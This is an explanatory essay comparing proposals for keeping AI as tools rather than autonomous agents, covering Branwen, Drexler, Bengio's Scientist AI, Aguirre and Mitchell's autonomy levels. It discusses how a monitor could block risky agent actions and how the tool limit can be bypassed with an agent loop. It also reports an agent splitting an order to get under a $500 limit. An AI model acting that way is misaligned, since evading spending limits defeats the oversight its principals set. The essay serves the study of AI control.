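The shop could recover the choice by having the agent stop once it had found the cause, show the three repairs and let the programmer pick. If that took five minutes, the whole job would take 35 minutes, still less than half the supertool's time. The agent would in effect become one of Karnofsky's tools when the programmer's judgement matters most. Asking at that point is reasonable, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than they refused individual commands.

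### Whether learning to act improves thinking

Branwen's third and most ambitious premise is that agents will also be better than tools at thinking, so a customer who only wanted advice would do better to get it from an agent. An AI system can learn faster if it chooses which examples to study, decides how long to work on a problem, and tries things to see what happens. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because those games reached positions that no human game contained.

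But many of the actions on Branwen's list don't threaten human control. A program that decides which part of a photograph to examine can't spend its owner's money. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a Go board, and its owner could use it purely as an adviser by having it display its chosen move. Developers can therefore train a system through action without releasing it as an agent.

The evidence from 2026 is similarly divided. The models that proved the local smoothing conjecture produced a document that people could check, which is the kind of output Karnofsky wanted from a tool. Programming is different because running the program is often the quickest way to test a guess about a fault. A tool that is only allowed to read the code has to guess or wait for a person to run it.

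Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, and it then does whatever a tool would do. Branwen acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent can learn when to stop acting. The incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026 show that agents have been bad at this.

### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler thought developers didn't have to choose between one great tool and one great agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal and proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the technology could keep improving without a general agent that improved itself.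 Some services might be agents, but progress wouldn't depend on them.

Branwen reads Drexler as predicting that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. So far that prediction looks only partly right. One general model can now write a speech, repair a program and search the web, and customers seem to like having these abilities in one model.

Developers build agents out of specialized parts. Mitchell and colleagues describe systems with separate components for planning, carrying out and evaluating the work. This division can make oversight harder, because information may be lost between components before any person sees it, and one agent may fail to pass on something another needs. Splitting an agent into services gives people more control only if somebody can see what the services pass to each other.

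### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for building advanced intelligence without building an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning scope to act on the world. They proposed keeping the intelligence, eliminating the goals and greatly reducing the affordances.

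Their system has two parts. A world model generates explanations for the data it has seen, and an inference machine uses those explanations to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The inference machine averages over explanations instead of relying on one. If two explanations fit the evidence equally well, and the chance of harm from a new drug is 90% under one and zero under the other, it should report 45%.

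People could use these estimates for research, or to check an agent's actions before it takes them. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks the rule the agent has to follow, under at least one plausible meaning of that rule, and would block the action if the chance is too high.

This could help with cases like the agent that split an order for office chairs to stay under a $500 limit. Suppose Scientist AI estimated a 40% chance that the manager set the limit in order to approve larger purchases, and the company blocked any action with more than a 5% chance of breaking a rule. The company would block the second order and could then ask the manager about the limit. Unlike a cap on the company card, this check would also cover renting the chairs. Bengio and colleagues add that the guard must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, which makes it an expensive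 interlock.

A newer version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), would change how the system learns by labeling most text as a claim that somebody made. If an advertisement calls a drug safe, the system records that the company called it safe and treats the drug's actual safety as an open question. Training never rewards the system for what happens after people use its answers, so it has no incentive to favor any particular outcome. Any agency comes from separate code that people can audit, and what that code may release depends on the system's own estimates of harm.

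They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system of this kind. To cause serious harm, such a system would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare to begin with and that nothing in the training favours them.

The proof covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or errors caused by too little data or computing power. The paper also sets requirements for labelling text but doesn't provide a finished method, so it is too early to say whether such a system could be as useful as an agent.

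If Branwen is right that acting improves learning, Scientist AI may fall behind. According to the 2025 paper, the system could still propose the experiments most likely to settle an uncertain question, and people could carry them out. That would recover some of the benefit of acting, but relying on people would again slow the process.

A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, doing it, and feeding back the results. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that technical safeguards need support from laws and international treaties.

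### Where to draw the line on autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, starts with legal limits on what developers can build. In an essay he has since expanded, Aguirre (2023) called for closing the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. He considers the combination dangerous, so a driverless taxi would remain acceptable because it is autonomous and very good at driving but can't do anything else. The website Keep The Future Human calls the permitted systems "Tool AI", a term Karnofsky used much more narrowly for systems that never act at all. Aguirre thinks the permitted systems could supply almost everything people want from more dangerous ones.

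The other proposal concerns fully autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed research and products then on sale and ranked agents by autonomy. At the lowest level, the AI model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then picks software tools and their inputs, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They conclude that risks to people rise with autonomy and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

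This single scale brings back the trade-off that Shneiderman wanted to escape. It fits the software fault fairly well but the driverless taxi less well, at least for a blind passenger.

The boundary of the highest level of autonomy is also hard to place. The paper's text describes a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and executes code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels mentions only creating and running new code, which coding agents already do routinely. Under the table's broader definition, developers have already built agents that the ban covers. The text's definition would let an agent write any code inside a sealed test environment, so the ban would depend on how well that environment is sealed.

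### What would enforce the limit

The proposals differ most in how they would keep a tool from becoming an agent.

| Proposal | What the person decides | What the machine may do alone | What would enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman's supertool | The plan and any corrections | Carry out directed work, such as focusing a camera | Product design, interlocks and outside oversight |
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Whether to act on a recommendation | Compare and explain options | Leaving out the code that acts |
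| Drexler's services | What each service is for | Complete its own task | The boundaries between services |
| Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI | What to ask, and what to do with the answer | Estimate probabilities and block risky actions | Training without goals, backed by law and treaties |
| Aguirre's Tool AI | Depends on the product | Anything that doesn't combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy | Legal caps on computing power, and liability |
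| Mitchell and colleagues' semi-autonomous agent | Which functions the agent has | Choose among those functions over many steps | Constraints on the code it can run |

A company that sells only tools can leave out the code that acts on a model's output, but this is a weak limit by itself, because anyone with access to a capable model, including a customer or competitor, can add that code. A language model produces text, and a separate program determines whether that text is treated as a command. In the 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, the sample code for a multi-step agent is a two-line loop.

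Bengio and colleagues argue that rivalry between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can stop this trend. They hope that a safe way to get most of the benefits would make governments more willing to agree. A single developer can choose to make tools, and for some customers that may be a good business, but the industry as a whole probably can't make the same choice without rules that bind everybody.

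Aguirre's cap on computing power would apply to every developer, but it targets intelligence more than agency. A cap low enough to prevent a very capable agent might also prevent an equally capable Scientist AI, and a smaller model allowed under the cap could still be run in a loop as an agent and delete a company's files.

His liability proposal is better targeted, because it would fall on the developers of systems that are general, capable and highly autonomous. It would also change the calculation for the online shop. Suppose 20 minutes of a programmer's time costs $30, an unreviewed repair has a 2% chance of doing $5,000 of damage, and a review would catch half of those mistakes. The review prevents $50 of expected damage for $30. It is worthwhile for the company paying for it if that company also has to pay for the damage, but not if the customers do.
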